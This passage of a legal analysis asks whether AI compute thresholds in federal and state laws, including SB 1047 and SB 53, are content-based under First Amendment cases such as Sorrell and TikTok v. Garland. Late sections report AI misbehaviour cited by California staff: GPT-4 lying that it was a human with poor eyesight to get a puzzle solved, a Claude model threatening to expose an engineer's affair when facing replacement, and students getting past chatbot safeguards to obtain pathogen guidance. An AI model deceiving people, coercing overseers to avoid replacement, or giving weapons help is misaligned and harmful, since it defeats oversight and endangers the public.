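The parade example supports a developer's claim that neutral text is not a complete defence. But Kennedy did not need the example to decide the case, because the text of Vermont's law was content-based. The government in his example is also hostile to particular demonstrators, and its rule has no other obvious use. Kennedy mentioned the rule's unjustified burdens as well as its purpose, so a threshold that only required a short report would be further from his example than a ban on training.

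Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Kagan, dissented. He saw Vermont's law as ordinary regulation of a commercial enterprise and warned that strict review of such laws would shift policy decisions from legislatures to judges. A state could make the same argument about the AI industry, but it would have to explain why the majority's response to Vermont's findings did not apply.

Vermont's findings hurt its case in Sorrell much more than Congress's praise for local news hurt its case in Turner. One explanation is that the text of Vermont's law was already content-based, while the text of the must-carry rules was neutral. The other is that Vermont described a message as the problem. A compute threshold backed by a finding about weapons instructions would have neutral text, as in Turner, but the finding would identify content as a source of harm, as in Sorrell. The concern would still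 differ from Vermont's, because Vermont objected to persuasion and took one side of a debate about medicines. That difference matters if a developer challenging the threshold has to prove that the government disagreed with a message, but much less if the developer only has to prove that the law's justification refers to content.

### Ranking the evidence

The Supreme Court has never set out a complete ranking of evidence about a law's purpose, but its reasoning supports roughly this order:

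| Evidence | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operative text | Very high | The legislature voted for it, and it determines what people must do |
| Enacted findings | High | The legislature voted for them as an explanation of the law |
| Committee reports | Moderate | A committee that studied the bill adopted them, but the full legislature did not vote on them |
| Sponsors' statements | Low | Other members may have had different reasons |
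| Signing or veto messages | Low | A governor cannot speak for the legislators who voted |
| Litigation briefs | Very low in the state's favour, but potentially high against it | Lawyers write them after the law has passed |

A law's operative text can show its purpose even when its threshold mentions only FLOP. A statute might use 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers and then require them to test whether their models give expert help with weapons. Its coverage would be neutral, but the testing duty would be good evidence of what worried the legislature. In Turner, O'Connor used the provisions on local news coverage this way. Kennedy gave them less weight, so one such duty might not prove the threshold's purpose.

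Enacted findings come next because they avoid Warren's main objection in O'Brien. The legislature adopted them together with the law, although every member may not have agreed with every sentence. A finding that identifies dangerous knowledge as a harm would probably be enough to show that the state had a content-based reason. A court would still have to decide how much that reason mattered if other findings described neutral dangers.

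It is less clear how much weight committee reports should carry. Warren ranked them above speeches, but he also showed how a judge can find a neutral concern in a report full of complaints about protesters. A single sentence about pathogens in a committee report should not decide a case. If several committees and the sponsors all gave that danger as their main reason, a developer would have a much stronger claim that the purpose was "manifest", though probably still a weaker one than if the law itself included such a finding.

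Sponsors usually know more about a bill than other members, but after O'Brien courts can't easily rely on their speeches alone. The Eleventh Circuit was similarly cautious about statements by the sponsors of Florida's social media law. A signing message is weaker still because it comes after the legislature has voted. A veto message explains why a bill did not become law, so it is weak evidence of a later bill's purpose unless legislators rewrote the bill to meet the governor's objections. If a president or governor creates a threshold by executive order, his explanation should count for much more because he made the rule.

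A brief is poor evidence of why legislators acted, since the state's lawyers can choose whichever reason sounds best in court, but it can still hurt the state's case. In Sorrell, Kennedy quoted Vermont's argument that marketing had "a strong influence on doctors' prescribing practices" and replied that a state may not restrict speech because it is too persuasive. When the must-carry case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), the law's defenders argued that it protected "diverse" and "quality" programming. O'Connor wrote in dissent that this defence strengthened her view that the Court had used the wrong framework three years earlier.

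Lawyers defending a compute threshold would therefore have to be careful about citing biological weapons. The danger of a pathogen may be their best evidence of a compelling state interest, but they would need to show such an interest only under strict scrutiny. Relying on that danger could help the developer show that strict scrutiny applies.

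## TikTok v. Garland: laws with both neutral and content-based reasons

Lawmakers who worry that a model could explain how to grow a pathogen often also worry that it could escape its developer's control. If they cite both dangers, a court has to classify a law with both a content-based reason and a neutral one. The Supreme Court came closest to doing that in January 2025, when it upheld the federal law on TikTok.

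### Data and manipulation

An American company runs TikTok in the United States, but the algorithm that chooses each user's videos is developed in China by its parent, ByteDance. Chinese law requires ByteDance to help with the government's intelligence work and to give the government access to private data. In August 2020 President Trump tried to ban dealings with ByteDance by executive order, but federal courts blocked the ban because he had exceeded his statutory powers. ByteDance and the executive branch negotiated over security measures throughout 2021 and 2022 without reaching an agreement.

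In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. Starting on 19 January 2025, it barred app stores and web hosts from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the case, violators could be fined up to $5,000 for each user who reached TikTok through them. A sale had to end any cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data with ByteDance.

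The government gave two reasons for the Act. One was that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users and on other people. A user who gives the app access to her phone's contacts shares the names, photos and job titles of people who may never have used TikTok. The government feared that China would use such data to blackmail people, track federal employees and conduct corporate espionage.

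The other reason was that China could secretly change which videos Americans saw. Government lawyers said it might do this with videos about Taiwan, for example.

The worry about data doesn't depend on what people post on TikTok. The worry about manipulation is at least arguably content-based, because it concerns what the videos say and how viewers might respond.

### Two approaches in the D.C. Circuit

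The government first argued that the Act needed no First Amendment scrutiny, comparing it to the closure of the bookshop in Arcara. The D.C. Circuit (2024) disagreed because the Act singled out a company engaged in expression. Judge Ginsburg then wrote that no Supreme Court case had directly addressed whether a justification like the government's makes a law content-based.

Ginsburg readily accepted that the data reason was neutral. He acknowledged that the manipulation reason referred to content but did not think it was improper, because TikTok could show exactly the same videos after a sale and Americans could still read as much Chinese propaganda as they liked. He thus distinguished a reason that refers to content from a wish to suppress that content, the same distinction that divides the two readings of Reed's second step. He did not decide which reading controls, but assumed that strict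 scrutiny applied and found that the Act survived it.

Ginsburg applied that assumption to the whole Act. In a footnote he agreed that the data reason alone would trigger intermediate scrutiny at most, but no party had identified any part of the Act that rested on data alone, so he held both reasons to the stricter standard. A compute threshold would be at least as hard to divide, because it is a single number adopted for all of the state's reasons. A court that followed Ginsburg would apply strict scrutiny to the whole threshold even if most of those reasons were neutral.

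Chief Judge Srinivasan, who agreed with the result, weighed the reasons against each other. He accepted that the manipulation reason was connected to speech, since it concerned viewers' reactions. But he thought it was only marginally content-based, if at all, because Congress would have objected to secret manipulation on any topic and in any direction. He suggested that China might even promote anti-Chinese videos to create an excuse for acting against the United States.

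Srinivasan weighed the manipulation reason against the data reason and a long history of similar laws. The Radio Act of 1912, for example, restricted radio licences to American citizens and companies. He concluded that the manipulation reason did not point to strict scrutiny strongly enough to outweigh everything else.

His approach would let a state count its neutral reasons for a compute threshold. But a legislature that fears instructions for making pathogens has a particular topic in mind, and it cannot point to a century of similar laws, so the state would have to rely mostly on the strength of its other reasons.

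### How the Supreme Court found the law neutral

The Supreme Court took up *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025) on 18 December 2024, heard arguments on 10 January and ruled a week later, two days before the deadline for a sale. The opinion is unsigned, and no justice dissented from the result.

The justices began with the text of the Act, which singled out TikTok because a foreign adversary could control it. TikTok could not escape the law by changing its videos. Another part of the Act did look content-based. It let the president designate other apps, but not those used mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel. The justices did not decide whether this exclusion depended on content, because it did not affect the provision that named TikTok. A court might likewise decline to rule on a developer's objection to an exemption elsewhere in an AI law.

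The Court then considered the Act's justification and called the data reason "decidedly content agnostic" because it neither referred to what anyone said on TikTok nor reflected disagreement with it. On that basis, the Court classified the Act as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, relying on the data reason alone.

The justices discussed manipulation only after that, in Part II.D of the opinion. If one content-based reason were enough to make a law content-based, they should have considered manipulation before choosing the level of scrutiny. Instead, they started from one good neutral reason and asked whether the other reason changed anything.

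### What Part II.D decided

TikTok argued that the manipulation reason "taint[ed]" the data reason, so the whole Act needed strict scrutiny. The justices replied that the challengers had cited no case in which the Court had chosen a level of scrutiny for an Act of Congress with both neutral and content-based justifications, and they did not choose one here. They also did not decide whether the manipulation reason was content-based, but assumed for the sake of argument that it was.

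The justices could still decide the case because the challengers had proposed a test. They argued that strict scrutiny should apply because Congress would not have passed the law without its worry about manipulation. The justices turned this into what they called a counterfactual analysis, asking whether Congress would have passed the same provisions for the data reason alone. They found that the record "adequately supports" the conclusion that it would have.

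A later court could therefore use a different test without contradicting the opinion. The Harvard comment on the case describes the Court as holding that a law with a content-based purpose may get intermediate scrutiny if the government would have acted anyway for a neutral one. That overstates the holding, because the justices expressly said they need not determine the standard for such cases. The Congressional Research Service wrote, more carefully, that the ruling "suggests" a law may count as neutral even if some members of Congress cite a content-based reason for it.

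The justices relied on three kinds of evidence:

- In its report on the bill, the House committee had written overwhelmingly about data. It described how much TikTok collected and how China could force companies to hand data over, and it listed five years of government efforts to deal with the problem.
- No legislator appeared to have disputed that TikTok's data practices were a security risk.
- The House had voted for the bill by 352 to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18. The justices said this "striking bipartisan support" made them especially wary of dissecting Congress's motives.

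The committee report is the best of this evidence, because it shows what the bill's supporters thought important before anyone sued. The lack of dispute is weaker evidence, because legislators can agree that a risk is real and still think it too small to justify forcing a company to sell its business. The votes show that the law was popular but not why. Senators were also voting on a larger bill that included military aid to Ukraine and Israel, so some of the 79 who voted yes may have cared little about TikTok.

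The challengers raised a good objection based on the text, which was that a concern about data didn't explain why Congress forbade ByteDance to cooperate with a new owner on the recommendation algorithm. The justices accepted the government's explanation that ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China and had refused to stop. That explanation is plausible, though it treats the provision most obviously about content as one about data.

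The way the government argued the case is also some evidence against the Court's conclusion that Congress would have passed the Act for the data reason alone. Srinivasan noted in the D.C. Circuit that the government was not asking the judges to uphold the Act on that reason alone. This does not prove that Congress needed the other reason, since lawyers naturally use every argument they have, but it makes the question look closer than it does in the Supreme Court's opinion.

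Based on this evidence, a state legislature could better protect a compute threshold if its committee reports discussed neutral dangers at length and nobody at the hearings doubted them. A wide margin in the final vote would help a little. But none of this would matter unless the neutral dangers could explain the provisions a developer was challenging.

### A narrow ruling

The justices warned twice against reading too much into the decision. At the start they said that the new technology and the hurried schedule called for caution. Later they stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding, which concerned a platform with a huge audience, a great deal of sensitive data and an owner that a foreign adversary could control. They said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

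No American AI developer has an owner like that. The justices also gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment about national security, and the Congressional Research Service warns that courts may be stricter when Congress cannot cite such concerns. A state could argue that biological weapons and attacks on power grids are also matters of national security, but it would be asking a court to trust the state's predictions about them, and state legislatures lack Congress's access to intelligence and its responsibility for defence.

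Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He had "serious reservations" about calling the Act content-neutral, and he was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation reason. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He voted to uphold the Act because he thought keeping the data from China was a compelling interest and the government had spent years trying milder remedies. The Court's opinion only assumed that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sotomayor wrote that it plainly did, and she joined the rest of the opinion.

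Gorsuch's doubts became more important in 2026, when he wrote the majority opinion in Chiles. He remarked there that a state may restrict expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to content. That sounds closer to TikTok's argument about taint than to the counterfactual question, although Chiles did not involve a neutral law with several reasons behind it.

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days. Schutzen writes in *TikTok on the Clock* that TikTok avoided a full ban through a restructuring deal announced in early 2026. The deal put its American operations into a joint venture with majority American ownership.

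### Does one content-based reason taint a law?

The Harvard comment, published in November 2025, argues that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny once it assumed that one of the government's reasons was content-based. On this taint view, strict scrutiny applies even if the legislature would have passed the law for a neutral reason alone.

The comment argues partly from precedent, criticizing the TikTok opinion for omitting Ward's emphasis on the government's purpose. It also relies on Justice O'Connor's separate opinion in Turner and on cases about religion. In one of those cases, Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for a baker who had refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, because members of the commission enforcing Colorado's neutral anti-discrimination law had shown hostility to his religion.

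The comment also warns that governments could exploit the counterfactual question. For example, a future Democratic administration might shut down 4chan, an online forum associated with right-wing extremism, because it disliked the posts, but say that it was fighting illegal activity. A court might find that reason sufficient. The comment argues that even when the government has a genuine neutral interest, its real aim may still be to suppress unpopular speech.

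In a footnote, the comment raises the possibility that some legislators supported the TikTok law because they wanted to suppress pro-Palestinian videos, a motive the justices did not consider. It quotes Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, as saying that the bill "had legs again" after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. His remark is thin evidence of that motive, but it illustrates a real weakness in the counterfactual question, which is that a court that compares only the reasons the government admits to may overlook the one that persuaded legislators to vote for the law.

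In *The Exception That Persists*, Wang and Lee criticise the ruling on different grounds. They argue that the law is not neutral if the government cites Chinese manipulation of videos to justify it, but that without this argument it is hard to explain why TikTok is more dangerous than other companies that collect a lot of data. They expect governments to learn from the case to describe worries about content as worries about "data flows" or "algorithmic risk".

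The second half of the paradox is overstated, because the government had a reason to treat TikTok differently. Other companies collect similar data, but most are not controlled by a parent company that must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. The prediction about relabelling is more convincing, and it applies to AI. A legislature worried about pathogen instructions could call the danger "loss of control" or "catastrophic risk" without mentioning what a model might explain.

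The main argument for the counterfactual question is that courts already use something like it elsewhere. In Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle (1977), a school board had refused to rehire a teacher, partly because he had phoned a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The Supreme Court held that the board could still win if it proved that it would have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, making the call would have left the teacher better off than keeping quiet. Similarly, a developer arguably should not escape a law just because some of its supporters mentioned pathogens, if the legislature would have passed it anyway.

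The taint view also faces Chief Justice Warren's objection in O'Brien that legislators can pass the same law again after giving different reasons. If they didn't mention pathogens the second time, the law would be the same but the public would get a less honest explanation of it.

But the counterfactual question is harder to answer for a legislature than for a school board, because a court has to imagine how dozens or hundreds of people would have voted without one of their concerns. Oddly, the justices said they were wary of examining Congress's motives, then speculated about what Congress would have done with different ones. They also did not say who has the burden of proof. In Mt. Healthy the government had it, and under the same rule a state with a vague record would lose.

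Neither view is entirely satisfactory, but the precedents behind the taint view mostly involve officials who were hostile to someone's beliefs. The Colorado officials disparaged the baker's faith, and the Florida city in Lukumi wanted to stop Santeria sacrifices. It makes sense to distrust every other reason such officials give. A legislature that fears a biological attack is not hostile to anybody's beliefs, so there is less cause to think that its neutral reasons are a disguise. The counterfactual question seems better for that kind of mixed record.

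### Later rulings

Courts have since cited the TikTok decision, but mainly for other points. Several states have restricted children's use of social media, and companies have challenged most of these laws. *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* concerned a Florida law covering platforms with "addictive features", such as certain ways of keeping users scrolling. According to *Content Neutrality for Kids*, a 2026 note in the Harvard Law Review, the trial judge cited TikTok in finding the law neutral because it would apply in the same way even if the platforms' content changed. The Eleventh Circuit also treated the law as neutral.

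The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) surveys such cases up to August 2026. It cites *TikTok* for the rule that a legislature may single out a company because of its special characteristics. In the cases it describes about which platforms a law covers, judges argued about the wording of definitions and exemptions and did not ask whether a legislature would have passed the law without a content-based reason. A law that exempts news and sports sites, for example, is content-based in its text, so a court need not examine the legislature's reasons.

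A compute threshold has no such wording, so it could become one of the first laws to make a court choose between the counterfactual question and the taint view.

### One threshold and four records

Suppose that a state bars companies from training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations unless they first take certain safety precautions. A court has already decided that the rule burdens speech and that its text is neutral. The court also reads Reed broadly, so that a reason can be content-based without any hostility to a message. The likely result depends on what legislators said when they passed the rule:

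| Reasons in the legislative record | Under the counterfactual question | Under the taint view |
|---|---|---|
| Models could teach people to make weapons | Content-based, strict scrutiny | Content-based, strict scrutiny |
| Models could teach people to make weapons, escape control or attack computers by themselves | Probably neutral, intermediate scrutiny | Content-based, strict scrutiny |
| Models could escape control or attack computers by themselves | Neutral, intermediate scrutiny | Neutral, intermediate scrutiny |
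| Large models give answers with the wrong politics | Content-based, strict scrutiny | Content-based, strict scrutiny |

**Weapons knowledge only.** The state's lawyers could argue that large models might also escape their developers' control. But the counterfactual question is what the legislators would have done, and nothing in the record suggests that they considered this danger. In the TikTok case, by contrast, the House committee had written about data before Congress passed the law. The state's best hope would be to persuade the court to read Reed more narrowly and look only for disagreement with a message.

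**Weapons knowledge and neutral dangers.** The two views lead to different results only with this record. Suppose the main committee report has twenty pages on models that break into computer networks by themselves and two pages on pathogens. A court could fairly easily conclude that the legislature would have passed the rule without the concern about pathogens. If the proportions were reversed, a court might well conclude the opposite, and the rule would get strict scrutiny under both views. Page counts can be misleading, though, because legislators may discuss pathogens at length simply because the danger is easy to picture, even if they find a runaway model just as frightening.

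The court would also have to check that the neutral dangers explain the same rule. They probably explain the compute threshold, since 10^26 operations is a rough measure of general ability and covers models that might do any of these things. But they may not explain every precaution. For example, a worry about autonomous attacks on computers would not explain a duty to test whether a model gives good advice on growing viruses. The court might then apply strict scrutiny to that duty and intermediate scrutiny to the rest of the law.

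Under the taint view, two pages on pathogens could be enough to trigger strict scrutiny. The Harvard comment does not say how minor a content-based reason must be before a court can ignore it. That question did not arise in the TikTok case, because the government relied on the manipulation reason in court. A judge sympathetic to the taint view might still disregard two pages that the full legislature never voted on.

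If the legislative record cites only neutral dangers, both views lead to intermediate scrutiny. An AI agent that shuts down a power station, for example, does harm without anyone reading its output. A developer could argue that legislators were secretly worried about pathogens, but it would need evidence. Legislators who left that worry out of the record would therefore be in a better position than those who admitted it, and neither view does much to prevent this.

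**Dislike of a model's politics.** Suppose the sponsors and the committee both complained that the largest models were too left-wing. The rule would be content-based despite its neutral wording under both views, and even under the narrow reading of Reed, because the state acted out of disagreement with the content of the models' output.

The case is harder if legislators disliked the models' politics but also sincerely feared losing control of the models. If they would have passed the rule out of fear alone, the counterfactual question leads to intermediate scrutiny, even though the state was also trying to punish an opinion. This is very close to the Harvard comment's 4chan example. A court could avoid this result by asking the counterfactual question only when the content-based reason is a fear of harm, and applying strict scrutiny whenever hostility to a viewpoint was a real part of the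 state's purpose. The TikTok opinion leaves room for that distinction because the justices assumed only that the manipulation reason "turns on content", not that Congress disliked anyone's message.

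## What lawmakers said when they set compute thresholds

President Biden and the California Legislature each chose 10^26 operations with several dangers in mind, including some that depend on a person learning something from a model and some that do not. A court asking whether the same threshold would have been adopted without the worry about knowledge would have to look closely at the wording, including wording that legislators changed or dropped.

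### Two numbers in Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, broadly trained models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

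Commerce was supposed to decide which models companies had to report. Until it did, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data (letters standing for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins), the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much.

If training such a model counts as speech, the lower figure looks content-based on its face, because it depends on what the training data are about. A developer could also use it as evidence about the higher figure, because Biden attached the same duty to both numbers and lowered the number for biological data, which suggests that he was using compute as a stand-in for danger.

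But the lower threshold is poor evidence of which danger the higher one was meant to address. A model trained on genetic sequences typically proposes new genes or proteins to a scientist who already knows what to do with them, rather than coaching a beginner through laboratory work, as people fear a chatbot might. The definition of a dual-use model is better evidence because it explicitly includes help for non-experts. That definition would also help the government, because it covers automated cyberattacks and loss of control, which can cause harm without anyone reading the model's output.

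Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court appears to have considered its thresholds before then. California's legislators used the higher number in both of their bills and left out the lower one.

### SB 1047 and weapons of mass destruction

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in early 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, includes his explanation of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, and that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations. He said safety tests had found no "hazardous capabilities" in those models, but had found warning signs that much larger ones might have some. He thought it was prudent to test models above 10^26 before releasing them. The committee's staff added that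 Biden's order used the same threshold.

Wiener's explanation doesn't mention any subject, but it is only as neutral as the bill's definition of a hazardous capability, which was the ability to enable any of several listed harms. The first was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. The list also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed autonomously, each causing at least $500 million of damage, and other threats of similar severity.

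The April version also covered models trained with less compute if they performed as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Senate Judiciary Committee staff asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The Legislature later dropped the performance criterion and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Performance is closer to what lawmakers cared about, but operations and dollars are easier to count.

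Assembly staff put more emphasis on loss of control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a June hearing, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that losing control of autonomous systems could lead to human extinction. Staff called the bill a strong framework for overseeing that danger. They also admitted that 10^26 might be the wrong number, because smaller models might become dangerous as training methods improved and models above the threshold "may end up being completely harmless". They wanted the new regulator to be able to update the figure, at least to avoid being overwhelmed by harmless models.

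The final text of August 2024 suggests more clearly that lawmakers were concerned about knowledge. The only specific dangers mentioned in the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) are that people might use AI to create and spread weapons of mass destruction and weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities". The definition of "critical harm" was broader and included crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. But its clause on cyberattacks plainly included a communicative harm, because it covered a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack as well as a model that carried out the attack itself.

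SB 1047 would also have restricted developers much more than SB 53 does. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A company challenging the law could have pointed to both this heavy burden and an enacted finding about weapons.

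Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Both objections were about how well the threshold fitted its purpose. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### How SB 53 narrowed the list

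Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the number and changed the dangers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a version that covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September the Legislature had rewritten that clause:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
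| Weapons of mass destruction | Causing or enabling their creation or use | Giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing them | Same as in July |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting an attack or giving precise instructions for one | Conducting an attack or assisting in one | Conducting an attack without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | With limited human oversight | With limited human intervention | Without meaningful human oversight |
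| Evading control | Not listed separately | Listed | Listed |
| Information already public | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

The July wording would have covered a man who learned from a chatbot how to break into a hospital's network, but the enacted clause does not because he carries out the attack himself. In September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the Legislature had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

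Whatever its reason, the Legislature removed instruction from the cyberattack clause and still kept the threshold at 10^26, which is useful evidence for the state. A court would not have to guess whether the Legislature would have passed the same threshold without the worry about knowledge, because it did so for one of the main dangers the law addresses.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" shows what worried the Legislature more clearly than any other part of the law. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident.

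**Giving expert-level help with a weapon** is mainly a communicative harm. The phrase could also cover a model that sends orders directly to laboratory machines, but the committee's comparison with a search engine shows that staff had in mind a model that guides a person.

Another clause covers AI that, without meaningful human oversight, attacks computers or commits murder, assault, extortion or theft. Most of this clause has nothing to do with what anyone learns. Extortion and "theft by false pretense" are partial exceptions, because they work only if the victim understands a threat or believes a lie. But the First Amendment does not protect extortion or fraud, so the state should have little difficulty with those crimes.

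**Evading the control of its developer or user.** This harm does not depend on a reader.

The definition then excludes information that a model outputs if the public can get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The risk from a chatbot reciting a published paper about a virus therefore does not count, but the risk from a chatbot combining scattered facts into a new set of instructions probably does.

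A developer would point out that this exclusion makes sense only if the Legislature thought information was part of the danger, since a runaway model would be no less dangerous if its output were already public. The exclusion also requires the developer to compare a model's output with other sources, much as an official in Gilbert had to read a sign to know which rule applied. This is a good argument about the duties that depend on the definition, but a weaker one about the threshold, because neither the exclusion nor the rest of the definition affects which models the law covers.

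A developer that passes 10^26 operations but has $500 million or less in annual revenue has fairly ordinary duties. When it releases a model, it must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

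The Legislature's findings are less specific than the definition. The Legislature found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through both malicious use and malfunction, and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. "Biological attacks" could mean that the model teaches the attacker or that it does the work itself, so a developer would need to consult the definition. Other findings concern accountability, competition and public trust.

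One finding also cites testimony from legislative hearings and the California expert group's report. The finding cites the testimony as reflecting advances in what models can do, which is not the same as endorsing every witness's reasons for worrying about them. A developer might argue that the Legislature adopted the testimony by citing it, including anything witnesses said about pathogens, but that argument seems weak.

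### Pathogens, runaway models and propaganda

The September 2025 staff analysis is much more explicit about knowledge. In it, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialised training used chatbots to look for ways to start a pandemic. Within an hour, the students got around the chatbots' safeguards and identified four possible pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to make them and which DNA-synthesis companies might not screen orders. Staff concluded that language models could make sensitive biological knowledge easier to get.

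They also explained why the bill groups its three dangers together. Before frontier models, they wrote, each of these capabilities "would have required expert-level knowledge". A developer would quote that sentence, but it covers models that use their expertise on their own as well as models that pass it on to a user.

Staff wrote at least as much about loss of control as about biological weapons. They described a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. In another test, a Claude model that was about to be replaced threatened to expose an engineer's affair. But staff also acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how serious the danger from rogue AI is.

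The passage on propaganda is the most awkward for the state. Staff warned that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, and that large parts of the population could become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors". One example was a Reddit bot that posed as a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. In Sorrell, the Supreme Court said Vermont could not restrict speech for being too persuasive. If concern about propaganda had been an important reason for the threshold, a developer could have argued that the state was hostile to certain ideas. Such hostility would matter even on the narrow reading of Reed.

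There is little sign that propaganda was an important reason. It appears in a general survey of AI's risks, but the Legislature left it out of both the findings and the definition of catastrophic risk. The analysis is also weaker evidence than the congressional committee reports in O'Brien and TikTok, because in California staff prepare an analysis before a hearing and members then vote on the bill, not the analysis.

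### Why 10^26 and not something else

None of these dangers explains by itself why lawmakers chose to count operations, but SB 53 gives other reasons in its criteria for updating its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. It must also consider similar federal and international thresholds, but none of the criteria concerns what a model can explain.

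Most of the reasons lawmakers gave fit into three groups:

| Reason | Where it appears | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Models could help people make weapons | Executive Order 14110, SB 1047, SB 53 | Mainly communicative harm |
| Models could give instructions for cyberattacks | SB 1047 | Communicative harm |
| Models could spread propaganda | September 2025 staff analysis | Communicative harm |
| Models could attack computers or commit crimes by themselves | Executive Order 14110 (cyberattacks only), SB 1047, SB 53 | Mainly other harm |
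| Models could evade control | Executive Order 14110, SB 53, staff analyses | Other harm |
| Developers can predict coverage and outsiders can check it | SB 53 | Administrative convenience |
| Other governments use similar thresholds | SB 1047 staff analysis, SB 53 | Administrative convenience |
| Smaller companies should not face heavy costs | SB 53 | Administrative convenience, broadly understood |

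Transparency fits none of these groups well. California wanted the public to know more about large models, whatever dangers they turned out to pose, so it required companies to speak.

Lawmakers developed the revenue test separately from the threshold for the number of operations. In July 2025 the committee proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups, and by September the Legislature had raised it to $500 million.

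The convenience of measuring compute can explain why a legislature used it instead of capability, but not why it wanted to regulate large models. To justify the threshold without relying on the worry about dangerous knowledge, the state would also need to identify at least one danger that is unrelated to the content of what models produce.

Committee staff called compute a proxy for catastrophic risk and noted that the department might recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities. If the Legislature adopted such criteria, the law's text might no longer be neutral.

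### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and lawmakers then passed amendments she had negotiated, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

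The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as SB 1047 did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced this with California's definition. They also changed the test for a "large frontier developer" from compute to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Hochul said the aim was to hold "the biggest developers accountable" for their safety protocols, but did not identify a particular danger in that statement (quoted in Davis Polk, 2026).

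Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking California's and New York's. The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither of the other states requires one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

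In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". "Catastrophe" could mean an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help or a blackout that a model caused by itself.

Companies can comply more easily if three states use one definition, which gives both states a reason for choosing 10^26 that California had to a lesser degree. A court could accept this reason as neutral, but it explains only why they copied California's number. To explain why they wanted to regulate frontier models, they would have to point to the dangers, and California's list of dangers begins with expert help in making weapons. Copying the list, though, is weak evidence of how much each item on it mattered to those legislators.

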